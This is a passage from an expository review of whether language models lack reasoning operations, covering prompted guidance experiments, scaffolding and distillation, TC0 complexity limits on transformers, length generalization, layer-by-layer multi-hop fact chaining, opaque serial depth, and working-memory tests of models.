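A direct test of this view is to tell a model when to use each operation and see whether it does better. For each type of problem, Li and colleagues took the seven-element sequence most closely associated with success and used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to turn it into written instructions. Fifteen open models then tried 50 problems of each of 11 types, with and without the instructions. Each model had earlier answered half of its problems correctly and half incorrectly.

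The five strongest models improved from 59.0% to 64.3% overall. They gained 9.7 points on ill-structured problems, which lack a clear goal or a known method, mostly because their accuracy on dilemmas rose by 18.8 points. Accuracy rose by 8.4 points on case analyses and 2.0 on design problems. The five weakest models lost 3.6 points overall, and one of them, DeepScaleR-1.5B, lost 13.1. Across all fifteen models, the instructions added less than a point on average. Li and colleagues think that following a plan while solving a problem is demanding in itself, so a weak model loses more from the distraction than it gains from the plan.

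The instructions explained how to carry out each step as well as when. Those for dilemmas ran to 1,215 words and gave five concrete actions for each element, such as separating the considerations that could change the choice from those that are merely emotionally striking. Li and colleagues do not report testing the same elements in a scrambled order, which would show whether the order matters or whether any long, sensible advice would have helped.

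The grading may also have inflated the gains. GPT-4.1 judged answers to open-ended problems against reference answers by Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had also written the instructions. A model following those instructions might produce answers more like Sonnet's, and so score better without reasoning better. This risk is greatest for dilemmas, which showed the largest gain.

Choosing problems by a model's earlier results can also mislead. A strong model that retries problems it failed will solve some of them without help, and a weak model will fail some problems it had solved by luck. This alone would make guidance seem to help strong models and harm weak ones. The revised study partly guards against this because the same judge graded the answers with and without guidance. The strongest models scored 59.0% without guidance, compared with 50% in their earlier results on the selected problems,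 so the comparison seems to account for at least part of the effect.

Cao and colleagues ran a cleaner experiment on a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their program asks the model for its two ratings, then applies a simple decision rule to them, fitted beforehand on 100 other problems, to either accept the answer or request another attempt. The prompt for the new attempt includes the earlier answers and the model's stated reasons for doubt, but leaves out the earlier working so that the model doesn't repeat it. When there are several attempts, the program uses a separate prompt, without the ratings, to choose among them.

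On 1,859 problems in science, programming and visual reasoning, accuracy rose from 48.3% to 56.9%. The largest gain was on hard programming problems, from 55.0% to 74.6%, while accuracy on easy ones fell slightly. Much of the overall gain came from making more than one attempt. Making four attempts at every problem and combining them gave 53.7%. The program averaged 2.4 attempts, so better control added about three points and cut the cost by nearly half. The fitted rule determined when to retry, so the experiment doesn't show that the model could have made that decision itself.

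A prompt can also make a model follow the cycle of planning, monitoring and evaluation that the psychologist Ann Brown described. *Think²* (2026) reports three times as many successful self-corrections with such a prompt. As in the study by Li and colleagues, the benefit depended on the model. The cycle worked well with models already trained to reason at length, but applying it to every problem could burden ordinary chat models.

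The text models that Li and colleagues studied are open models from 2025, chosen partly because commercial models show only a summary of their reasoning. Cao and colleagues tested models available in the spring of 2026. It is unclear whether models released since then still fail to act on their own doubts.

### From scaffolding to capacity

Scaffolding is software that prompts and directs a model from outside. A simple example is a watchdog, a second copy of the model that checks whether the first is making a particular mistake, or whether now is a good time for a particular move. Supporters of the first view argue that if a model never reconsiders its plan on its own, but does so competently when the watchdog suggests it, then its weights can already support both recognising the moment and performing the operation, because the two copies have the same weights. Developers could then record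 many such sessions, delete the watchdog's messages, and train the model on what remains until it reconsiders without a reminder. Training a model to reproduce a better system's output in this way is a form of distillation.

The first half of this argument is sound. If a short prompt can bring out an operation, the architecture allows it and training has not left it out. But the prompt may contribute more than it seems to. Someone had to decide which mistake the watchdog should look for, and answering yes or no about one named operation is easier than choosing among all operations at every step.

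The difference is larger when the moments that call for an operation are rare. Suppose a task has 1,000 steps, the model should backtrack at ten of them, and the watchdog is right 90% of the time on both kinds of step. It will catch nine of the ten but also raise 99 false alarms at the other 990 steps, so only one interruption in twelve will be justified. A model could therefore do well when asked about a single well-chosen moment and still be poor at finding such moments itself.

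The watchdog also adds its own computation and reads a short, fresh text, while the main copy may be working from hundreds of pages. The main copy may therefore be unable to do alone what the pair can do together, at least not without stopping to write the same question to itself.

The step from scaffolding to training is less certain. The weights can represent the operation, but training may have to create the link from a situation to the operation, and whether it can do so is a question of what is learnable. Training on edited sessions might establish the link only for situations like those in the sessions. A model could learn to reconsider its plan after a failed test in a short program and still not do so in the second week of a project. The method also works only for moves that someone thought to ask the watchdog about. People seem to learn when to use an operation through practice and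 seldom describe these habits, so there may be little text from which a model could learn them.

Some evidence suggests that training can teach a model when to use operations it already has. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) triggered reasoning behaviours inside models that had only been pretrained, using versions trained further to reason to select the moments. This recovered about 76% of the further training's benefit when that training was reinforcement learning, but only 11% when it was imitation of another model's solutions. Similarly, *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) describes an internal state related to backtracking that exists before reasoning training but triggers backtracking only afterward. The 76% figure comes from mathematics problems with checkable answers,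 where good timing tends to earn a reward.

Some supporters of this view are puzzled that scaffolding has helped less than they expected. If models have all the operations, scaffolding should be able to make up for their poor judgment about when to use them. These supporters are unsure whether good scaffolding takes more work than people have yet put into it or whether the view is wrong.

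## The view that the architecture rules some operations out

Scaffolding would also help less than expected if some operations were missing altogether, since no prompt can make a network compute something it is unable to compute. On the second view, the transformer's design guarantees that some operations are missing. A transformer sends a ten-word question and a ten-thousand-word question through the same number of layers. If a task needs a chain of dependent steps that gets longer with the input, a long enough input will require more steps than the layers can perform, whatever the weights. How soon this happens depends on how much a parallel method can shorten the chain.

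### Eight swaps in three rounds

Five cups, A to E, stand in places 1 to 5, and somebody swaps them two at a time. An observer can update the order after every swap:

| Swap | Places exchanged | Order afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | ABCDE |
| 1 | 1 and 2 | BACDE |
| 2 | 2 and 3 | BCADE |
| 3 | 4 and 5 | BCAED |
| 4 | 1 and 3 | ACBED |
| 5 | 3 and 4 | ACEBD |
| 6 | 2 and 5 | ADEBC |
| 7 | 1 and 4 | BDEAC |
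| 8 | 2 and 3 | BEDAC |

Each order depends on the one before, so eight swaps take eight dependent steps and a thousand swaps take a thousand.

As with adding numbers in pairs, several people working together can finish sooner. Five digits can describe any rearrangement by giving the place each cup comes from. The first two swaps together make 23145, which means place 1 holds what was in place 2, place 2 holds what was in place 3, and place 3 holds what was in place 1. People can work this out without knowing where the cups started, so four people can each combine a pair of swaps at the same time. Two people then each combine two neighbouring results, and one person combines the last two.

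| | Swaps 1–2 | Swaps 3–4 | Swaps 5–6 | Swaps 7–8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 23145 | 32154 | 15432 | 43215 |
| Round 2 | 13254 (swaps 1–4) | | 34512 (swaps 5–8) | |
| Round 3 | 25413 (all eight) | | | |

Combining 23145 with 32154, for example, means taking the digits of the first in the order that the second gives: third, second, first, fifth, fourth. The final result, 25413, stands for BEDAC, the same order as before. Each round halves the number of results, so *n* swaps take log₂ *n* rounds, rounded up. That is ten rounds for 1,000 swaps and twenty for a million. The number of rounds grows very slowly but without limit, and a finished network can't add layers.

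### The class TC0

Computer scientists make this argument precise by comparing transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple gates that turn input bits into an output bit. TC0 is the class of problems that circuits of constant depth can solve with NOT, AND, OR and MAJORITY gates. Constant depth means that the longest path from an input bit to the output is the same for inputs of every length. The number of gates may grow with the length of the input, but no faster than a fixed power of it. A MAJORITY gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. Every gate except NOT may have any number of inputs.

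*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes why a transformer with a fixed number of layers falls inside this class. Each calculation in a layer can be replaced with a small circuit of constant depth. The hardest calculation is the average that attention takes over up to *n* positions, and its circuit uses MAJORITY gates. The circuits for all the layers are then stacked, and their total depth doesn't depend on the input because the number of layers doesn't. The argument works for any weights, so training can't take the transformer outside the class.

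What a transformer can compute depends on how precisely it stores numbers. The usual proof allows about log *n* bits for each number. With a fixed number of bits, a transformer can't spread its attention evenly over a very long input, and it falls into a smaller class without MAJORITY gates. Other assumptions also change the limits. *Encoder–Decoder Transformers* (Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues, 2026) studies networks with fixed precision and no information about word order. Such a network can check whether a text contains exactly five *a*'s but can't tell whether *a*'s outnumber *b*'s. With unlimited precision, it can compare the two counts but can't check for exactly five *a*'s. A proof that transformers can't perform some operation is therefore always about a particular mathematical model of a transformer.

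### What is proved and what is conjectured

Fixed-depth transformers with log *n* bits of precision provably stay inside TC0, but nobody has proved that tracking five cups lies outside it. The tracking problem belongs to NC1, the class of problems that circuits can solve with two-input gates and a depth that grows as log *n*. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) explains that tracking five or more objects is among the hardest problems in NC1, because every other problem in the class can be converted into it. If constant-depth circuits could track five cups, TC0 and NC1 would therefore be the same class.

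The impossibility results for tracking depend on the two classes being different, as most specialists believe they are. The results apply only to five or more cups. Rearrangements of four cups break down into parts that behave like counting, so constant-depth shortcuts exist for them, but rearrangements of five don't break down this way.

Few results in this area have been proved. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, it is still open whether TC0 contains every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time, which would be far more surprising than its containing NC1. Fakti's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that until an OpenAI preprint in November 2026, the known lower bounds on the size of general circuits for comparable problems were only linear in the input. Widely held beliefs about complexity are also open to challenge. The News' *AI models challenge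 one of Computer Science's biggest assumptions* describes an announcement by OpenAI and Anthropic that their AI models disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, on which hundreds of studies rely. Three researchers central to the hypothesis are helping to organise an independent review of the announced results. The hypothesis concerns running time, so even a confirmed disproof would not bear directly on TC0.

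### Depth that grows with the list

Even if the conjecture is true, it implies only that every fixed-depth network fails at some length. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) worked out what that length might be. They proved that a transformer with 4⌈log₂ *n*⌉ + 5 layers can track cups through *n* steps, where the brackets mean rounding up. The same holds for any task that needs only a fixed amount of memory. Their construction combines partial results in rounds, much as the helpers do with the cups.

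By this formula, 32 layers are enough for 64 steps and 80 layers for 262,144. Merrill and Sabharwal, who leave out the rounding, give 107 and about 440,000. Some setting of the weights can certainly reach these lengths, and a cleverer construction might go further.

They proved a similar result for deciding whether a path connects two points in a network, which is the problem behind chaining many facts. A path of up to eight links exists if some midpoint lies within four links of both ends, so each round doubles the length of path that the transformer can check. This takes 18 + 2⌈log₂ *n*⌉ layers for *n* points, so 32 layers can handle 128 points. But the construction also needs *n*³ blank tokens as working space, or about two million for 128 points. By the same formula, 80 layers could handle two billion points, but the construction would then need about 10²⁸ blank tokens.

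Branching problems follow the same pattern. Finding the US state whose highest mountain is the lowest requires first finding the highest mountain in each state, but those searches can all run at once. *Compositional Reasoning with Transformers, RNNs, and Chain of Thought* (Yehudai, Amsel and Bruna, 2025) proves that *L* − 1 layers are enough for any tree of such questions *L* levels deep. If TC0 and NC1 differ, no fixed number of layers is enough for all trees.

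Merrill and Sabharwal also tested whether training finds suitable weights. They trained transformers with 6 to 24 layers on 100 million lists of rearrangements of five objects, and recorded how far into a list the best networks remained at least 95% accurate. The number of layers needed was close to 4.8 log₂ *n* − 15.8, where *n* is the length of the list, so a list twice as long needed about five more layers. By this formula, six layers can follow about 23 rearrangements and 24 layers about 310. Doubling the width of a six-layer network added only about seven rearrangements.

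Unlike these networks, which were trained only on this task, general-purpose language models do far worse than their depth would allow. Lee (2026), in *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, asked a current model, Qwen3.8-27B, to combine two rearrangements of five items. Without visible reasoning, it was right 3 times out of 100 and usually just repeated the second rearrangement. When it wrote out intermediate steps, it was right 96 times out of 100. Combining two rearrangements takes a single round, so the depth limit can't be the cause of the failures. The model may never have learned to combine them in one pass, or it may have misread the notation.

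The theorems therefore limit how many state updates a model can make in one pass, but they give little support to the idea that models cannot update a state at all.

### Impossible, or learned only for short inputs

A network can also fail on long inputs because it learned a method that works only at the lengths in its training data. The ability to handle longer inputs than those is called length generalization. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) includes a task that combines tracking four objects with counting in a cycle of five. Constant-depth circuits can solve this task at any length, yet the transformers trained on it needed more layers for longer inputs. Failure on longer inputs is therefore poor evidence that an operation is impossible for the architecture.

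Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) studied this second kind of failure in *Born a Transformer*, using tasks that transformers can represent. In the retrieval tasks, a model sees a string of letters and digits followed by a cue, and has to give the character just before or just after the place where the cue appears in the string. If the cue appears there more than once, the task specifies the first or the last occurrence. In the copying tasks, the model repeats a string forwards or backwards, with or without repeated characters.

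Their predictions come from C-RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to ones that transformers can learn in a form that works at any length. If a task has a C-RASP program, it has been proved that a transformer will generalise to longer inputs, under an idealised account of training. If it has none, experiments suggest that the transformer won't generalise, but nobody has proved this. The programs for "after" and "before" are equally easy to write, so the theory predicts no difference between the two directions.

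The researchers tested four models from 2024, two sizes each of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, on 1,500 strings at each of five lengths from 10 to 50 characters. They then trained the older GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, on inputs of up to 100 tokens and tested it on inputs of 101 to 200 tokens.

| Task | Does theory predict length generalization? | Llama and Qwen, up to 50 characters | GPT-2 after training, at up to double the length |
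|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve, cue occurs once | Yes | Fairly good after the cue, worse before it | Perfect |
| Retrieve at the first of several cues | Yes | Poor, and worse before the cue | Perfect |
| Retrieve at the last of several cues | No | Poor, and worse before the cue | Accuracy falls |
| Copy, no repeated characters | Yes | Good forwards, worse backwards | Perfect |
| Copy, with repeated characters | No | Near perfect forwards, worse backwards | Accuracy falls |

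Retrieving the character after a cue was easier than retrieving the one before it in every model, at every length and with every prompt. The cause seems to be pretraining. A model continues "K7 … K" with 7 by using two attention heads. The first records at each position which token came before it. The second, called an induction head, attends to the position that follows an earlier K and copies its token. The backward version needs a head that attends to the earlier K and copies the token recorded there as coming before it. Such a head is no harder to build, but next-token prediction rewards the forward version far more often. The difference largely disappeared after the models were trained on the tasks themselves. Removing the heads for either direction then ruined copying in that direction and left the other intact.

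The same bias appeared in a more practical test. The Llama models could list the entries of a software project's history in the given order almost perfectly, but their accuracy fell when they had to list them in reverse.

Pretraining also gave the models abilities that the theory doesn't predict, such as near-perfect copying of short strings with repeats. When the models copied longer passages of nonsense Latin, about 500 tokens long, errors began almost exclusively at tokens that had appeared before with different continuations. This fits the theory, since a head that finds its place by matching a single token can't distinguish between those occurrences. But almost any copying method would tend to make errors there, so the pattern doesn't prove that the theoretical limit is responsible.

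Veitsman and colleagues conclude that pretraining improves some abilities without removing the limits on length. The evidence that these limits persist after further training comes only from GPT-2, a 2019 model. They leave open whether such limits matter for a model trained on very long texts, since such a model may seldom encounter longer ones. Nobody seems to have repeated the tests on current models, so the forward bias is best treated as a finding about the models of 2024.

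### The claim that networks can't compute exactly

*Comprehension Without Competence* (Zhang, 2025) makes the much stronger claim that transformers trained to predict text can't carry out exact symbolic operations at all, even short ones, and instead imitate them by matching stored patterns. The paper's central proof concerns the MLP. Each unit outputs its input if it is positive and 0 otherwise, so the MLP computes a surface made of a finite number of flat pieces. The product *xy* is curved everywhere, so no such surface can equal it for all real *x* and *y*.

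That is correct, but it doesn't apply to whole numbers with a limited number of digits, because a surface made of flat pieces can pass exactly through any finite set of points. A single unit can multiply two binary digits, since max(0, *x* + *y* − 1) equals 1 when both digits are 1 and 0 otherwise. Merrill and Sabharwal's proofs include a direct counterexample to the general claim. They construct seven transformer layers that divide one whole number by another and return the exact quotient and remainder, provided the number being divided is no larger than the current position in the text. The construction assumes idealised attention that puts all its weight on the best matches.

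Zhang also argues that multiplication lies outside TC0 because carrying is serial. This is wrong, since whole-number multiplication is a standard example of a problem inside TC0. Long multiplication adds up shifted copies of one number, and a constant-depth circuit of MAJORITY gates can add many numbers at once.

In Zhang's experiments, three models each tried 20 five-digit and 20 ten-digit multiplications, with the steps laid out in the prompt. On five-digit numbers, Claude Sonnet 4 got every answer right, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 95% right and GPT-4o got 5%. On ten-digit numbers, all three got every answer wrong, although Claude and Gemini got at least 95% of the individual steps right and went wrong in the final addition. Claude's perfect score on five-digit numbers would be hard to explain if exact operations were impossible, and failures that begin only with longer numbers look more like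 a limit on length.

Those models date from 2024 and the first half of 2025. In November 2026, Lee gave newer models lists of 1,000 room swaps among five people. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each got all five lists right, reasoning in writing without tools. Zhang's claim is about models that don't reason in writing, so a test within a single pass is more relevant. Lee trained a small classifier to identify rearrangements from the internal states of a model with only 0.8 billion parameters. It identified about 13 million of them without an error, and made one error on the same number of new ones. Recognising a symbol is easier than calculating with it, but this result is hard to reconcile with Zhang's argument that the many everyday uses of a token blur its exact meaning.

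Zhang may still be right that training tends to produce stored patterns where an algorithm would be better. If so, the problem is in what models learn, and different training could change that.

### Feedback and changing weights

Other arguments that some operations are missing compare transformers with the brain. In the brain, signals travel both forward and backward between areas, and connections between neurons change while a person thinks. A transformer's layers run in one direction, and its weights stay fixed while it answers.

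Feedback lets a network run more rounds of computation, but it doesn't expand what the network can do in each round. A loop that runs ten times does the same work as ten copies of it stacked in a row. Merrill and Sabharwal rely on this in their main construction, which repeats one block of layers. Running the block a set number of times gives an ordinary transformer of the corresponding depth.

The one-way flow through the text also limits how a transformer can revise an interpretation. In "The old man the boats", a reader who reaches "the boats" goes back and reinterprets "man" as a verb. A transformer that reads from left to right can't change its state at "man" after reading later words. It has to build the new interpretation at a later position, which it can do because it can still attend to the earlier words.

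Changing weights would let a model store something new and use it later. Within a single text, attention can do much the same, since an induction head can predict 7 after K if the pair has appeared just once before. Kolaitis and Sengupta also cite a proof that a transformer with fixed weights and unlimited written steps can simulate any computer, including one that simulates a network whose weights change. Fixed weights therefore don't strictly rule out any computation, but the proof doesn't establish how much time or memory the simulation would need. A model with fixed weights can keep notes on a method, but it has to read and follow them every time, and it can't merge the steps into a faster one with practice, the way people do in Taatgen's theory.

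### State-space, recurrent and hybrid models

State-space models such as S4 and Mamba are also in TC0, although they seem better suited to tracking cups because they read a text in order and update a fixed-size state at every token. They are in TC0 because they restrict how a token can change the state, which lets training process a whole text in parallel. In the experiments in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, S4 and Mamba needed more layers for longer lists of rearrangements, as transformers did, although they were better at approximate tracking. A single layer of an older design, the recurrent neural network (RNN), learned to track five objects over lists of any length, as did a variant of S4 that lets each token determine the whole update.

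An RNN has this ability, but it has other limitations. It has to process tokens one after another, and its fixed memory prevents it from copying arbitrarily long strings, which a transformer can do easily. Yehudai and colleagues proved that the memory an RNN needs for branching questions depends on the order of the input. Memory proportional to log *n* is enough if the parts arrive in a convenient order, but in the worst order it has to grow in proportion to *n*.

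Hybrid models combine attention layers with state-space or recurrent layers. If every layer stays inside TC0, a fixed stack of them does too, so mixing attention with Mamba's layers doesn't remove the limit. A hybrid with even one layer whose update is unrestricted could in principle track five cups through a list of any length and still use attention to copy.

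## The view that one forward pass is too small

The third view concerns what one particular network can do with a ten-word question, which proofs about lists of any length don't settle. It holds that a deeper or wider transformer could perform the operation, but that this network has to produce a token before it has finished. The operation may need more dependent steps than the network's layers can provide, or more intermediate results at one time than its running states can hold.

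Neither shortage matters much if the operation breaks down into steps that words can express, because the model can write them out and use a new pass for each. Supporters of this view therefore worry mainly about operations that don't break down into such steps. For example, a mechanic may know from a clicking noise what is wrong with an engine but be unable to explain how they know. If that judgment weighs hundreds of faint cues against one another, writing down a few of them won't help a later pass much, so the model has to do the weighing in a single pass.

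### A hundred steps

The computer scientist Jerome Feldman made a similar argument about the brain. In *Computational Constraints from Biology* (1984), he observed that intelligent activity seems to involve remarkably few sequential steps. *Neural Representation of Conceptual Knowledge* (Feldman, 1986) reports that people react within a few hundred milliseconds on a wide range of tasks, which is about 100 times as long as a neuron takes to switch. The brain therefore can't carry out a sequence of much more than 100 neural steps in that time. Feldman used this "100-step rule" against theories that treat the mind as a conventional computer. A machine that fetched and executed instructions one by one would be far too slow if it were built from neurons, so the brain must do a great deal in parallel.

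GPT-3 has 96 layers, and Lunt argues in *My AI Predictions for 2027* that it therefore can't solve a problem requiring more than 96 steps per token. Lunt's example is the Collatz procedure, which halves a number if it is even, and triples it and adds one if it is odd. Starting from 27, the procedure takes 111 steps to reach 1. According to Lunt, a model asked for that count can't work it out before the next token, although it may have memorised the answer.

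The 96 steps in a forward pass and the 100 in a quick human reaction are different kinds of step, so the similar totals don't show that the two processes are about equally long. As Mallon points out in lecture notes on the 100-step argument, the number of steps depends on how much each step does. Pressing a print button is one step for the user and a great many for the computer. A neuron combines signals from roughly 10,000 others and passes on only a few bits, whereas a transformer layer uses information from the whole text and revises thousands of numbers at every position.

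The brain can also send signals through the same neurons repeatedly, so someone who needs more than 100 steps, or a few hundred milliseconds, can continue from where their thinking left off. A language model can continue too, but only by generating more tokens. Later passes can still attend to the states at earlier positions, so Lunt is wrong to write that the model's working memory is wiped after every token.

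Counting layers therefore doesn't reveal which operations fit into a pass. That takes experiments on particular operations.

### Two, three and four hops

Chained facts are a convenient test because an experimenter can lengthen the chain one link at a time. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) invented 500 people and 20 relations between them, such as "instructor" and "teacher". They sorted them into five levels of 100 people and linked each person to people one level up. Then they took small networks with GPT-2's 12-layer design and trained them from scratch on every individual fact ("Jennifer's instructor is Robert") and some of the possible questions ("Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?"). The networks had to give the answer as the next token. The test questions combined the same facts in ways the networks had not seen.

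With enough training questions, the networks answered two-, three- and four-hop questions almost perfectly. The table shows the smallest tested amount of training that gave at least 80% accuracy.

| Hops | Possible questions | Training questions needed | Share of possible questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 50% |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 25% |
| 4 | 16,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 12.5% |

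Three hops thus took 10 times as much data as two, and four hops took 100 times as much. Accuracy rose abruptly, and was still only 6% with a million four-hop questions. On a smaller dataset, with 250 people and 10 relations, the multiples were 5 and 20. Yao and colleagues describe the growth as exponential. That fits the results, but it is based on three chain lengths, and they didn't try fewer than 20,000 questions for two hops. The networks needed a smaller share of the possible questions as the chains got longer.

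These results bear more on what networks can learn than on what fits into a pass, because the same 12 layers were enough for all three chain lengths. Longer chains needed more training data, and deeper versions of GPT-2 needed the same multiples of data on the smaller dataset. The researchers also tried four-hop questions in which the first two relations never varied. These still required four lookups, but there were only as many combinations as in the two-hop task, and 20,000 questions were enough. The high data requirement therefore came from the number of combinations rather than the length of the chain. Training on shorter chains first also cut the requirement for four hops from 100 times the base amount to 5 times.

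The evidence about depth comes from the networks' internal states. Yao and colleagues trained simple classifiers to identify the people in the chain from these states, and found that only the states at the last position before the answer contained all of them. They then used activation patching at that position, substituting a state from a question that differed in only one person in the chain. Replacing the first person had the strongest effect in layer 1, replacing the second mattered mainly in layers 2 and 3, and replacing the third and fourth mattered in later layers. The network was looking up the people one after another in successive layers.

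If each lookup takes a layer or so, a shallow network should run out of layers. On the smaller dataset, it did:

| Accuracy | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hops | 31% | 96% | 97% | 100% |
| 3 hops | 13% | 55% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 hops | 25% | 38% | 83% | 95% |

The networks needed three, four and five layers to get above 90%, so each extra hop took one more layer. This is the clearest example of the third view, though the test was small and used artificial facts.

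### Width in place of depth

Yao and colleagues also prove that depth has to grow in proportion to the chain. In their questions the relations come before the name, so the positions that contain the relations can't take the name into account. Everything that the last four positions need to know about the relations has to reach them through attention. Suppose the network has *L* layers with *H* attention heads each, and its states are lists of *d* numbers with *p* bits per number. Then at most 4*LHdp* bits can get through. For some sets of relations, there are so many different chains of length *k* that distinguishing them takes more than *k*/2 bits. It follows that

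*L* ≥ *k* / (8*pdH*).

The proof assumes that the name doesn't affect which positions the attention heads attend to, and Yao and colleagues leave open whether the bound holds without that assumption. The bound is also extremely weak in practice. For their networks, which had 12 heads and states of 768 numbers, the formula requires a second layer only when the chain is more than a million facts long, assuming 16 bits per number. The theorem therefore can't explain why a four-hop question needed five layers.

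The formula does show that width can substitute for depth. A network could combine relations in pairs, as with the cup swaps, before looking up any person. The combined relation "the teacher of the instructor of" corresponds to a list of 100 answers, one for each person it might apply to. That list takes about 660 bits, and a state of 768 16-bit numbers has 12,288, so in principle there is room for it. The number of rounds would then grow only with the logarithm of the chain's length. The trained networks instead used the serial method, which needs less working state but more layers.

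### Answers that appear early

Large pretrained models don't always resolve a chain in order. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-J (2021) and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 (2024) on questions about real people and places with up to four hops. To see what an internal state contained, they copied it into a blank in a different prompt and read what the model wrote there. They used only questions that the model answered correctly and for which it could also supply each separate fact.

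On two-hop questions, the entities became readable in the expected order. In Llama 3, the intermediate entity became readable at the question's subject around layer 5 on average, and the answer at the end of the question around layer 10. On four-hop questions, the answer became readable around layer 4, before the first intermediate entity did at about layer 6. This reversal was weaker in GPT-J, where the four-hop answer became readable after the first intermediate entity did at the subject, but before the intermediate entities did at the end of the question.

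Liu and colleagues suggest that early layers recall a broad range of facts associated with the words of the question, and that attention in later layers picks out the relevant ones. The early recall is somewhat like a hunch. Someone who hears a long question about a Japanese car maker that ends "... and what is the capital of that country?" may think of Tokyo before working through the middle. When the researchers disrupted the early-layer states at the end of the question, the right answer became less likely, so the early recall seems to contribute to the result. It contributed more in the weaker model and on longer chains.

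The number of hops in a question is therefore a poor guide to how many dependent steps a model takes to answer it. In Yao and colleagues' invented world, relations are random, so a model has no patterns to guess from and each hop requires a layer. Real facts have many regularities, which a model can use to answer questions that would otherwise require more dependent steps than it can perform. The finding may not carry over to current models, which are much larger than these two.

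### A fact in the wrong layer

A network can also fail to combine two facts even when it has enough layers and has learned both. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer network on 40,000 invented facts and about 274,000 two-hop questions. They left 2,000 of the facts out of the questions, so the network learned those only as single statements. They then tested whether it could combine these facts with others to answer two-hop questions.

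The model could use a reserved fact as the first link but never as the second, because its upper layers had never learned the reserved facts in a usable form. On two-hop questions, the lower layers identified the intermediate entity by layer 5, and the upper layers then had to apply the second fact to it. But when the network learned a fact as a single statement, the lower layers did the lookup and the upper layers only translated the result into an output. In the researchers' tests, a simple linear formula predicted the last layer's state from layer 5's almost perfectly for single facts, but considerably less well for two-hop questions.

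Lunt argues that models like GPT-3, whose widest layers have 49,152 units, are too wide as well as too shallow. In Lunt's view, the width lets them store hundreds of partial versions of a rule in different places without ever learning the general rule. Lunt offers no experimental evidence for this, and the essay's list of things models can't do is out of date. But Zhang and colleagues' network had a problem of this kind, because it needed a second copy of each fact in a higher layer.

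To fix this, they made the upper four layers identical to the lower four, so that the network ran the same four layers twice. A fact learned in the first round is then available in the second. The similarity between the fifth layer's state for an intermediate entity and the first layer's state for the same entity also rose from about 0 to 0.81, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means the same direction. Accuracy with a reserved fact as the second link rose from near chance to 97%, and with two reserved facts it reached 84%. With a design based on Llama, these accuracies were 83% and 54%. On real facts written in ordinary language, accuracy was between 62% and 79% across the two designs.

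The looped network ran through as many layers as the original but had only half as many distinct ones, so a lack of depth can't have caused the original's failure. A forward pass can therefore have enough layers and still be too small for an operation, if the network can perform the operation only in its early layers but needs it in later ones.

### Counting the operations in a pass

Layers are a crude unit of depth, because designers can put more or less computation into each one. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, count arithmetic operations instead, because they wanted to know how much reasoning a model could do without producing anything people can read. Their measure, opaque serial depth, is the length of the longest chain of dependent operations between two readable points. In an ordinary transformer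 the readable points are the tokens, so the measure covers one forward pass.

Adding two numbers, multiplying them, taking the larger of them, or applying a function to a single number each counts as one operation. Operations that don't depend on each other can happen at the same time and together count as one. Adding *n* numbers in pairs takes log₂ *n* rounds, rounded up, so adding four numbers takes two rounds.

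A tiny network might have one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each hidden unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and replaces a negative total with 0.

| Part of the network | Multiply | Add | Replace negatives | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer (one input per unit) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer (four inputs per unit) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
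| Output (four inputs) | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Whole network | | | | 9 |

Brown-Cohen and colleagues did the same calculation by hand for Google's Gemma 3 models. At the longest prompt each model accepts, the depth is at most 4,490 for the model with 1 billion parameters, 6,206 for 4 billion, 8,754 for 12 billion and 11,662 for 27 billion. Prompt length has little effect on these figures. For the largest model the bound is 11,322 + 20 log₂ *T*, where *T* is the number of tokens, so doubling the prompt adds 20 operations.

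These figures are upper bounds, since nobody can rule out a shorter way to compute the same function. They also measure only computation. A sum of 4,096 products takes 13 operations in sequence, but those aren't 13 steps of reasoning. Another model in the study had a depth of 4,096 operations across 28 layers, or about 146 per layer, whereas Yao and colleagues' networks used about one layer per fact. A depth of 11,662 therefore doesn't mean that Gemma can chain thousands of facts before it answers.

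The measure is more useful for comparing designs and asking which problems have no shallow solution. One example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues is planning when actions have uncertain results. Under widely believed conjectures, no reasonably sized circuit can solve this problem in general if its depth grows only as the logarithm of the problem's size. A network of fixed depth might still plan a few moves ahead in one pass, but long plans would need more passes.

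### Storage and manipulation

Psychologists test the other resource, working state, by asking people to hold items in mind while doing something with them. In *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, de Langis, Park and colleagues (2026) gave such tests to six open models from 2024 with 7 to 72 billion parameters. They varied the wording of the instructions in 30 ways, because models can be sensitive to it.

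| Task | Models' accuracy | People's typical accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat 50 digits | 99–100% | 0% (most manage about 7 digits) |
| Repeat 15 digits backwards | 0–83% | 0% (most manage about 5) |
| Check sums while remembering numbers | 92–99% | 53% |
| Judge sentences while remembering words | 66–98% | 48% |
| Say whether a letter matches the one three back | 67–85% | 75% |

The models stored far more than people can, but most had trouble even reversing 15 digits. De Langis and colleagues conclude that models have a large memory but are weaker at manipulating what is in it.

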